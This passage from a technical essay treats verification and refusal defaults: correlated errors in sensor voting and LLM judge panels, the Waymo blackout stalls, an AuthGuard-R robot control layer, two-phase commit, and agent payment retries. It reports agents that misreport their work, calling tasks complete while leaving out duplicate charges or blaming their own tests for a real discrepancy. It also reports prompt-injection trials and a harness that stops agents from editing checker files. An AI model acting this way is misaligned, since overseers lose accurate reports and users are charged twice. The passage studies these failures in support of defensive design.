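6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*τ* + *βλ*

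For the example this is 0.0022 trips a year, or one in about 450 years.

The opposite error is a failure to trip when the danger is real. Suppose a sensor gets stuck at a normal reading twice per million hours (*d*), and that nobody notices until the yearly test (*T* = 8,760 hours). A stuck sensor has then been useless for half a year on average, so the probability that a single sensor fails when needed is *dT*/2, or 0.0088. Ye's formulas for the voted arrangements are:

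- one-out-of-two: ((1 − *β*)*dT*)²/3 + *βdT*/2
- two-out-of-three: ((1 − *β*)*dT*)² + *βdT*/2

Two-out-of-two voting has no redundancy against this error, because either stuck sensor prevents the trip. Its probability of failure is simply *dT*.

| Voting | False trips per year | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.044 | 0.0088 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.088 | 0.00053 |
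| Two-out-of-two | 0.0022 | 0.018 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0022 | 0.00072 |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. One-out-of-two voting makes a missed danger about 16 times less likely than with a single sensor but doubles the false trips. Two-out-of-two voting cuts false trips by a factor of 20 but doubles the risk of missing a real danger. Adding a third sensor makes both errors less likely than with a single sensor. The break-even rule identifies the less harmful error given the existing evidence, whereas another sensor adds evidence and can make both errors rarer.

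On these numbers, one-out-of-two voting looks slightly safer than two-out-of-three, but the formulas assume that nobody ever bypasses the function. The two probabilities differ by 0.00018, so bypassing the one-out-of-two function for that fraction of the year, about 1.6 hours, would cancel its advantage. One-out-of-two voting also causes about 0.085 more false trips a year. If operators left the function bypassed for an average of 19 hours after each extra trip, the advantage would be gone, and a longer average would make one-out-of-two voting the more dangerous arrangement.

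### Failures with a common cause

In the two-out-of-three arrangement, common-cause failures account for almost 99% of the false trips, although they are only 5% of each sensor's failures. Independent failures cause a false trip only if two sensors fail within the same 24 hours, and the probability of that is the product of two very small numbers, whereas a common cause needs to occur only once. In the example, independent failures cause about 0.003 false trips per million hours and common-cause failures about 0.25.

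If the failures were independent, the same three sensors would cause a false trip about once in 32,000 years instead of once in 450. Faster repairs would hardly help, because they reduce only the false trips from independent failures. Common causes account for a smaller share of failures to trip, 61% for two-out-of-three and 83% for one-out-of-two, because a stuck sensor can go unnoticed for months, giving a second sensor much longer to fail.

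The 5% in this example may also be optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. For dangerous failures that the system had not detected automatically, they estimated common-cause shares of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For transmitters, they estimated 15%, compared with the handbook's 6%. The results varied a good deal between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

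Raising the common-cause share from 5% to 15% raises the probability that the two-out-of-three arrangement fails when needed from 0.00072 to 0.0015. The arrangement is then almost six times less likely to fail than a single sensor, compared with twelve times at 5%. The effect on false trips is less certain because, as Lundteigen and Rausand warn, the two errors can have different common-cause shares. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing, but it can't make one close by mistake.

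These formulas also leave out false trips that don't come from a broken part. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a flame detector that mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire. All three detectors in a voting arrangement may be working properly and still react to the same reflection.

### Checkers that share mistakes

The same arithmetic applies when several language models vote on whether an agent's work is complete. Refusing finished work corresponds to a spurious trip, and accepting unfinished work corresponds to a failure to trip. Designers of these panels often choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes.

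In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judge which of two responses was better in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

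The correlation between the models' errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. When failures are rare, this correlation is roughly comparable to the common-cause share in the plant formulas. With a share of 0.56, a single pressure sensor would miss real danger only 1.8 times as often as three sensors with two-out-of-three voting.

More judges don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information, with the formula

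*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed, so a few of the errors may be matters of opinion. But on a second test with more clear-cut answers, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones.

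A case can therefore remain unclear, and the refusal default can still apply, even after unanimous approval. In the earlier customer records example, accepting the claim was better only if the probability that the migration had finished was above 0.95. If a panel's unanimous approval were as reliable there as in Kohli's test, that probability would be about 0.91, and the claim should still be refused. A designer who assumed independent errors would have calculated 0.9998 and switched off the old system.

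Redundancy can still be worthwhile when errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran them all on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, whereas 115 times would be expected if the versions failed independently. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent. Grouping the versions in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If failures had been independent, the average would have fallen below one.

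A shared mistake can also enter before the check begins. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes this happening in a data pipeline that compared two satellite catalogues and counted how many objects they disagreed on as to whether the object was still in orbit. Two programs built on different technology computed the count, and the pipeline accepted it only if their results matched. Both programs got 932, but the correct figure was about 220.

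Both programs used the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit". The unlisted codes included those for objects that had exploded, collided or docked with another craft. A fail-safe rule here would have prevented the error. When Rovai changed the program to draw no conclusion from an unlisted code, it found 208 disagreements, and a later check confirmed all of them.

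Rovai then asked three Claude models to write independent checks of the faulty program, 75 in all, and 72 of the checks also produced 932. Supplying the catalogue's own definitions of the codes hardly helped, since 29 of the 30 checks written with them repeated the mistake. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the problem, because it stopped at codes it could not classify and listed them. The experiment covers one task and one family of models, but it suggests that asking a model for an independent check isn't enough to get one.

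Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models' errors were barely correlated with those of weaker open-weight models (0.07 on average). Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six strong judges and 93.3% for the three best, since independent errors help less when there are too many of them.

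Checking an agent's claim against a different kind of evidence may help more than checking it with a different model. Under IEC 61511, designers should consider whether their layers of protection differ in kind, whether they are physically separate, and whether one cause could defeat several of them, for example by plugging both the relief valves and the sensors. Two models that read the same misleading log could both be wrong for the same reason, like two sensors on one blocked pipe. For an agent that sends refunds, a more independent check would compare a model's reading of the conversation with the bank's record of the payment.

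Common causes can produce false refusals too. Suppose three checkers run on the same company's servers and those servers go down. All three verdicts are inconclusive, and if each counts as a refusal, the vote is three to zero against work that may be good. The outage would also delay every other completion claim made during it. For similar situations in plants, IEC 61511 requires designers to identify states that are safe one at a time but hazardous together, such as several units releasing gas into the same flare system.

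## Robotaxis that stopped in the San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused hundreds of cases in which the software in Waymo's driverless taxis could not determine whether to cross a junction. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, had programmed the cars to wait for a person's answer in such cases. That evening the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked traffic, buses and emergency vehicles.

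### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car may go, and the car stays where it is until the answer arrives.

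Waymo (2026) gave its timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. Around 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and tried to park its cars or call them back to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

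The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. The first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to make room for the units behind them. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a stopped car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of the units, although dispatchers had messaged the company to avoid the area. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire truck on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

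Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo said at a hearing in March that the same surge in requests had slowed the hotline. The emergency route to a human therefore failed along with the ordinary one.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. In seven of the incidents, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA cautions that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage in its records, and that staff were too busy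 to record many incidents.

### How one cause fills a queue

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the other 63. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage began, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each stop.

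The cars could handle most dark signals without help. On an ordinary day, their requests for help have unrelated causes and arrive at different times, so a small staff can answer them promptly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts that staff at about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. During a blackout, hundreds of cars can need help within the same hour.

A simple model illustrates how quickly requests can outpace the staff who answer them. The numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published how often its cars send requests. Suppose 800 cars share a staff that can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car sends a request every 80 minutes, 10 arrive per minute and hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout makes each car send one after every 20 minutes of driving, the fleet starts sending 40 a minute, twice what the staff can answer, and a queue builds up. Waiting cars send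 no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are waiting and the 400 still moving send 20 requests a minute. Each waiting car then stands in the street for about 20 minutes.

In general, let *N* be the number of cars, *a* the minutes of driving between one car's requests, and *m* the number of answers per minute. When *N*/*a* is greater than *m*, about *ma* cars keep moving and each request waits about

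*N*/*m* − *a*

minutes. The number of moving cars does not depend on the size of the fleet. With 1,600 cars and the same staff, 400 would still be moving, while 1,200 would be standing for an hour each. SFMTA asks regulators for emergency planning requirements that grow with the fleet, on the ground that the risk grows with it.

The model doesn't account for stopped cars blocking each other. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A blocked car can't use an answer until the car in front of it moves, so staff who handle requests in order of arrival waste some of their answers. Before Waymo had explained what happened, Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests could make the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

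The queue also changes the break-even rule, where *p* is now the probability that crossing is safe. Suppose a wrong crossing is 1,000 times as bad as a wait of a few seconds. The car should then cross only if *p* is above 0.999. If waiting would instead block an ambulance for 20 minutes, and that is 100 times as bad as the short wait, the threshold falls to 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. The software in a single car cannot calculate this threshold, because the harm from waiting depends on how many other cars are waiting and who is stuck behind it.

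### Whether the cars should have waited

A collision at a dark junction can kill someone, whereas waiting there usually does not. There is no collision in either Waymo's or the city's account of the evening. At the March hearing, a Waymo representative said the company's cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse in San Francisco than human drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The figure is Waymo's own and covers all of its driving, so we can't tell from it how much the cars' habit of waiting contributes.

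A quick answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on remote assistance from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Hurrying assistants through a backlog would presumably produce more wrong answers.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. On this view, a car may stop when it is unsure, as long as the company runs no more cars than its staff can handle. Waymo told the supervisors that it had held off because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

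The first argument against waiting is that a car stopped in a junction forces other drivers to swerve around it. Such a car does not meet the first of the four conditions behind the railway default, which is that the stopped state is safe and stays safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for that state for four years, and he sees the San Francisco jams as an example of why one is needed.

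It is also unclear how many of the stops were false refusals. According to Waymo, only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed the help it asked for. Most cars did drive on, but that doesn't show whether they needed the answer to do so.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described an alternative to waiting in the lane. It told the Senate that if no assistant responds to a request, its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office points out that this kind of fallback assumes the vehicle can get off the road without human guidance. A car at the front of the line at a junction whose traffic lights are out may have to cross the junction to reach a parking space.

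### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment and would now adapt them to its larger fleet. It would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively". By the end of January it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that in March Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said the cars would not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a regional outage.

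Telling the cars about a blackout lowers the threshold for crossing and also raises *p*. A single dark signal could have several explanations, such as a camera fault, but in a known blackout it has very probably just lost power. One person establishes the cause once, and the answer reaches every car in the region, which reduces the number of requests. In the model above, halving the requests helps about as much as doubling the staff. But marking a region by mistake would mislead every car in it at once, so false acceptances could then have a common cause too.

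The same remedy would suit companies that send their agents' unclear completion claims to human reviewers. If a log server fails, the reviewers may receive hundreds of inconclusive verdicts that look like separate cases. Sorting the verdicts by cause before anyone reads them would show that the only question is whether the logs can be recovered.

Regulators have said more about emergency response than about the cars' decision to wait. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to tell the Commission at a conference in January how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. In May, the Commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. In August, they approved an expansion of the service in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004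 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit operator had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that the safety of the cars on the road was the responsibility of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Their letter does not assess what went wrong in December.

The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. When officials close an area, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet out of it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. CDLLife reported that the DMV can also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. In the queue model, this is the most direct way to reduce the number of cars standing in the street.

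Three other stoppages in 2026 had different causes. On 31 March, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) adds that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, that some cars stopped on an expressway and that passengers got out amid traffic. There were minor collisions but no injuries. A single fault apparently stopped the cars directly, rather than by overloading staff.

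On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco traffic after the fireworks, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car that stands still long enough can become unable to drive away when the road clears.

The third stoppage came during floods on 18 November. By Waymo's account, the company had watched the storm approach and was already running fewer cars when it paused service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Reducing the fleet early is close to what Koopman had recommended, but a flood and a blackout are too different for a fair comparison.

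### Refusing progress but allowing retreat

Waymo's cars needed the same kind of permission to clear a junction as to continue a trip. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a control layer for robots that separates the two. An operator signs a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and a time limit. A language model plans the steps, and a program checks each one against the signed mission. A second, independent check tests whether the step is physically safe. The robot acts only if both checks pass.

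In an example for AuthGuard-R, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model changes the plan. The new route is safe, but AuthGuard-R blocks it because text in front of a camera has no authority to change a signed destination. The robot can stop, ask the operator, or continue under a newly signed mission.

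AuthGuard-R defaults to refusing an ordinary mission step when the mission has expired, a field is missing, information about the robot's state is outdated or the checking program crashes. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that this makes the robot less available when the network or the clock fails. They therefore propose a small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy allows each action only under narrow conditions.

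Releasing force is on the list because stopping is not always enough. If a robot arm traps someone's hand against a table and then freezes, the hand stays trapped. The equivalent for a robotaxi would be permission to clear the junction and park without waiting for an answer. This would be difficult because the car would still have to cross traffic safely, and hundreds of cars would be looking for parking spaces at once.

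Emergency permissions can also create a loophole. In an early test, the robot was supposed to return to base only if a trusted reading showed that its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition. AuthGuard-R therefore let the robot return without such a reading, and refused the same action once the researchers added the condition. An attacker who can fake an emergency could use such a gap to make a robot abandon its task.

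The evidence for the design is mostly about attacks. In 240 trials with planted instructions, two language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and AuthGuard-R refused all of them. It also accepted all seven legitimate actions in a separate test, but a system that wrongly refused a third of legitimate actions would still pass such a small test about 6% of the time. The trials did not include a network or clock failure, when the emergency actions would matter most.

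## Database transactions and payments with an unknown outcome

Unlike a robotaxi that waits for an answer before crossing a junction, a program that sends a payment request and gets no answer may already have moved the money, because the sender can't tell a lost request from a lost reply. Database engineers had protocols for this problem by the 1980s. One of them includes a default of refusing, which is safe for reasons that rarely apply to AI agents.

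### A payment that times out

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops and the agent receives only a timeout error. It would receive the same error if the request had never arrived. If the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again, the customer pays twice. If it assumes the payment went through but the request was lost, the subscription stays unpaid.

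On a railway, treating an unclear state cautiously means stopping the train, but treating an unclear payment as "not done" is a reason to pay again. In the break-even rule, *p* is now the probability that the payment went through, *A* the loss if it stays unpaid and *R* the loss if the customer pays twice. If a missed payment costs $15 in late fees and a double payment costs $45 to sort out, sending the request again is cheaper only if *p* is below 15/60, or 0.25.

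*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes two attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 to send $200 to each of eight coworkers in a simulated version of the payment app Venmo. In both, the first payment, to Alex, went through but returned a server error. In one attempt, the agent looked up its payments to Alex, found the $200 and paid the other seven. In the other, it sent the payments again without looking, and Alex received $400. That emptied the Venmo balance, so the last payment was charged to the user's card. The benchmark's checker accepted both attempts because it tested only whether each coworker had received a payment of $200.

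The possible responses to such an error have these results:

| | Send again at once | Stop and report | Look first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment had not gone through | Paid once | Unpaid | Paid once |
| The payment had gone through | Paid twice | Paid once | Paid once |

### Two-phase commit

Databases avoid the dilemma by making changes provisional until everyone involved has agreed to them. Suppose a bank moves $500 between two accounts on different servers. Server A has to subtract the money and server B has to add it, and the bank needs both changes or neither. A third program, the coordinator, runs a procedure called two-phase commit, which Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck (1986), in *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System*, describe in detail:

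1. Each server makes its change provisionally, keeps the information needed to undo it, and locks the account so that no other transaction can use it. The coordinator then sends both servers a "prepare" message.
2. A server that can go through with the change writes a "prepared" record to disk and votes yes. A server that cannot votes no, undoes its change and releases its lock. One no vote cancels the whole transaction.
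3. If both votes are yes, the coordinator writes a "commit" record to disk. Only then does it send "commit" messages to the servers.
4. Each server writes its own commit record, sends an acknowledgement and makes the change permanent. Once the coordinator has both acknowledgements, it can discard its information about the transaction.

The coordinator has to write its record before it sends a "commit" message. If it sent the message first and then crashed, server A might commit while the restarted coordinator cancelled the transaction.

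### Why "no record" can mean "abort"

Suppose the coordinator crashes after server A has voted yes. When the coordinator restarts, it finds no commit record and cancels the transaction. Server A is still waiting and asks for the outcome. The coordinator now has no information about the transaction, so it answers "abort" under the rule that Mohan and colleagues call presumed abort.

This answer is safe because the coordinator must write a commit record before any server can commit, and must keep that information until every server has acknowledged the decision. A server that has acknowledged has its own record and never needs to query the coordinator. So if a server queries the coordinator about a transaction and the coordinator has no record of it, no server has made its change permanent, and server A can undo its own.

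The coordinator can safely treat a transaction with no record as cancelled only because the protocol guarantees that the record of a committed transaction is kept for as long as anyone might ask about it. The rule also saves work, since the coordinator can discard its record of a cancelled transaction immediately, without waiting for acknowledgements.

Mohan and colleagues also designed the opposite default, presumed commit, because most transactions succeed. Changing only the default answer to "commit" would be wrong, because in the crash just described, server A would make its change permanent although the coordinator had cancelled the transaction. The coordinator must also write the names of all the servers to disk before it sends the first "prepare" message. After a crash, it uses this list to tell every server to abort, and it keeps the record until they have all acknowledged. A missing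 record then reliably means that the transaction committed, so a default of "yes" can be as safe as a default of "no", provided that every "no" leaves a record.

### Waiting with the account locked

A server that loses contact with the coordinator can cancel its part of the transaction if it hasn't voted yet. Once it has voted yes, it can't, because the coordinator may already have committed and server B may have added the $500. If server A then cancelled alone, the money would be in both accounts. Server A can't commit alone either, because if server B had voted no, the money would be in neither account.

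Server A therefore has to wait, with the account locked, until it can reach the coordinator again. Database engineers call this blocking. Like a stopped robotaxi, the waiting server holds up others, because every transaction that needs the account has to wait too.

Mohan and colleagues accepted this drawback because they expected a coordinator to fail very rarely in the short period between the vote and the decision. They designed an extension that let a waiting server ask the other servers for the outcome, but never implemented it because it required more messages even when nothing failed. Instead, they let the operator list the waiting transactions and force one to commit or abort. A wrong guess would leave the databases inconsistent, so they suggested that the operator telephone the coordinator's site and ask for the outcome if only the connection had failed.

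### How often agents repeat an action

The payment calls that researchers have tested with agents have no "prepare" step. The service acts as soon as the request arrives, so there is nothing provisional to undo. Agent software still often includes tools that repeat failed calls. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times, and similar components for LangChain.

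Sah and colleagues tested this kind of retry on 12 business workflows, including wire transfers and database changes. In each run the service carried out the request, but the confirmation got lost. With two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, blind retries produced a duplicate in 58% of runs. The agents completed 79% of the workflows when nothing went wrong, but they recovered from the lost confirmation in only 21% of the runs they could otherwise complete.

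When the connection failed before the request had any effect, the same retries recovered 78% of those runs without creating duplicates. "Not done" was true in those runs, but the agent could not confirm this from the error. In four workflows where the service had completed only part of the change, blind retries never succeeded. In one of them, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

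These experiments imposed the retry, whereas Lia and Dipta let 16 models decide what to do after an ambiguous error. The models mishandled it in 54% of runs, mostly by repeating an action that had already gone through. The app often rejected the repeat, but the action took effect twice in about 22% of all runs. Agents left a failed action undone in only about 0.1% of runs. The instructions probably contributed to this imbalance, since they told the agents to act on their own and never ask for confirmation. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each mishandled about 12% of runs, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5.

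### Looking before repeating

An agent can often find out whether a payment went through by querying the account. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes building this step into the software around the agent. After an ambiguous error, a program checks whether the intended result exists and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Only "false" allows a retry. If the answer is still "unknown" when the permitted attempts run out, the program reports failure without repeating the action.

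At the highest fault rate, this check reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% and raised task success from 64% to 100% in a task to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. The success measure did not count every duplicate as a failure, since all runs with the check succeeded even though 20% had duplicates. The study used one model, two tasks and 25 runs for each condition. In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried did about as well as those that checked and then retried.

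Checking before retrying works only if the query shows the true state. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, social media and other work. The study compared each agent's actions with a hidden ledger of everything that had taken effect. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, six leading models almost always checked first and produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way and arrived 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models produced duplicates in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

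In those runs the agent looked, correctly found nothing, and sent the request again before the first one arrived. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them used a listing that showed new entries only after two or three minutes. They waited for that delay but not for the additional time the original request needed to arrive.

Li proves that no amount of observation can solve this problem in general. Suppose an agent reliably completes a lost payment by resending it within some time *T*. If the first request is instead delayed by more than *T*, everything the agent can observe before resending is the same as if the request had been lost. It therefore resends the payment, and the customer pays twice.

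The proof does not apply if the agent knows the longest possible delay, because it can wait that long before checking. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait gave the correct result in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 minutes.

A misleading check can be worse than no check. In runs with faults, the leading models produced duplicates 13% of the time when they could not look up an action's result, compared with about 30% when they could look it up but could not safely repeat the action. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

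### Making repetition harmless

The alternative is to change the service so that repeating a request does no damage. Engineers call an operation idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an alarm for seven o'clock is idempotent, but sending $200 is not.

An idempotency key gives a payment this property. The sender creates a unique string for each intended payment and includes it in every attempt. The service stores the key with its response, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored response instead of charging the card again. This also works if the first request arrives after the second. In the break-even rule, the key reduces *R* almost to zero, so the threshold *A*/(*A* + *R*) rises almost to 1. Treating an unclear payment as not done is then nearly always right.

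In Li's standard setting, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. When Li made every such action accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs without further help, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". Sah and colleagues found a similar effect. Their agents attached keys from the start, but most services ignored them. When every service honoured the keys, recovery rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

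The agent also has to choose the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key for a timed-out request and displayed an irrelevant one beside it. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the irrelevant key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". In the other 30 cases, Luna retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times, although a safe retry was available. Two larger models in the same family made no such mistakes. If software assigned one key to each intended action, the model would not have to choose.

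Payment companies' idempotency keys prevent duplicate payments only under certain conditions. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, repeating a request with the same key in the first version of its API returns the stored response, even if that was a server error. The sender may therefore avoid a second charge without learning whether the first succeeded. Stripe can delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key starts a new request, so an agent that resumes a task two days later could pay again. At Adyen, the protection depends on a database of earlier requests. If that database is unavailable, the service returns an error, and the merchant can either pause payments or send them without a key and risk a duplicate payment.

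### When "not done" is safe to assume

Treating an action with an unclear outcome as not done is safe only if its effects can be withheld, harmlessly repeated or undone. Two-phase commit withholds them until the coordinator decides whether to commit, and idempotency keys make repetition harmless. Undoing gives weaker protection. A company can refund a second charge, but Li still counts it as a duplicate because the customer paid twice. Nobody can recall an email that the recipient has read.

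Someone also has to notice the duplicate payment before they can undo it. Refusing the agent's completion claim leaves both payments in place, and the agent rarely warns of the duplicate when it makes that claim. In 90% of the 1,279 runs in which Li found a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, so someone reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

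## When the checker is at fault

When a checker refuses an agent's work, the agent usually gets another attempt. If the checker is at fault, the agent can use up its remaining attempts on work that was already finished. The software around the agent therefore has to distinguish bad work from a faulty checker, even though both sometimes produce the same error message.

*Bounded Loops*, by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, describes an agent harness that ends a task only when a checker outside the agent's control accepts the work. Whoever sets up the task lists the files the agent may not change: the checker's code, its reference data and the settings that determine which tests it runs. After every turn, the harness scans the workspace and stops the run if the agent has altered any of these files. The checker reads the files the agent produced but not the agent's account of them, so a confident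 closing message does not affect the verdict.

The checker can return one of three verdicts. "Pass" means it read the work and the required condition holds, "reject" means it read the work and the condition does not hold, and "incapacity" means it could not judge the work. Only a pass completes the task, so the other two are both refusals. After a rejection, the harness sends the checker's message to the agent, which tries again until its budget runs out. After an incapacity verdict, the harness stops the run with an error.

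### One unreadable file, two responses

Suppose an agent has to write a document in JSON, a common data format, and a checker compares it with reference data in the same format. The checker stops because one of the files is missing a bracket and can't be parsed. If the file is the agent's document, the checker should report the error so the agent can fix it. If it is the checker's reference data, another attempt is pointless because the agent isn't allowed to change that file. The file's contents and the error message can be the same in both cases.

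Bhardwaj and colleagues assign fault according to who owns the file that caused the problem. The list of protected files exists before the run begins, so the harness only has to look the file up. The verdict is inconclusive if a protected file is missing or unreadable, or if the command that starts the checker is faulty. If a file the agent had to produce is empty, missing or garbled, that always counts as a finding about the agent's work. Sorting failures by how serious they look, with crashes and parsing errors blamed on the checker and failed comparisons on the agent, would treat a missing bracket the same way whether it was in a protected file or in the agent's.

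The ownership rule also takes the decision away from the agent, which is a poor judge of it. In three of the failed tasks that Li and colleagues read, the agent noticed a discrepancy while checking its work and blamed something other than the work, in one case a defect in its own tests. The grader later failed all three on the point the agent had dismissed.

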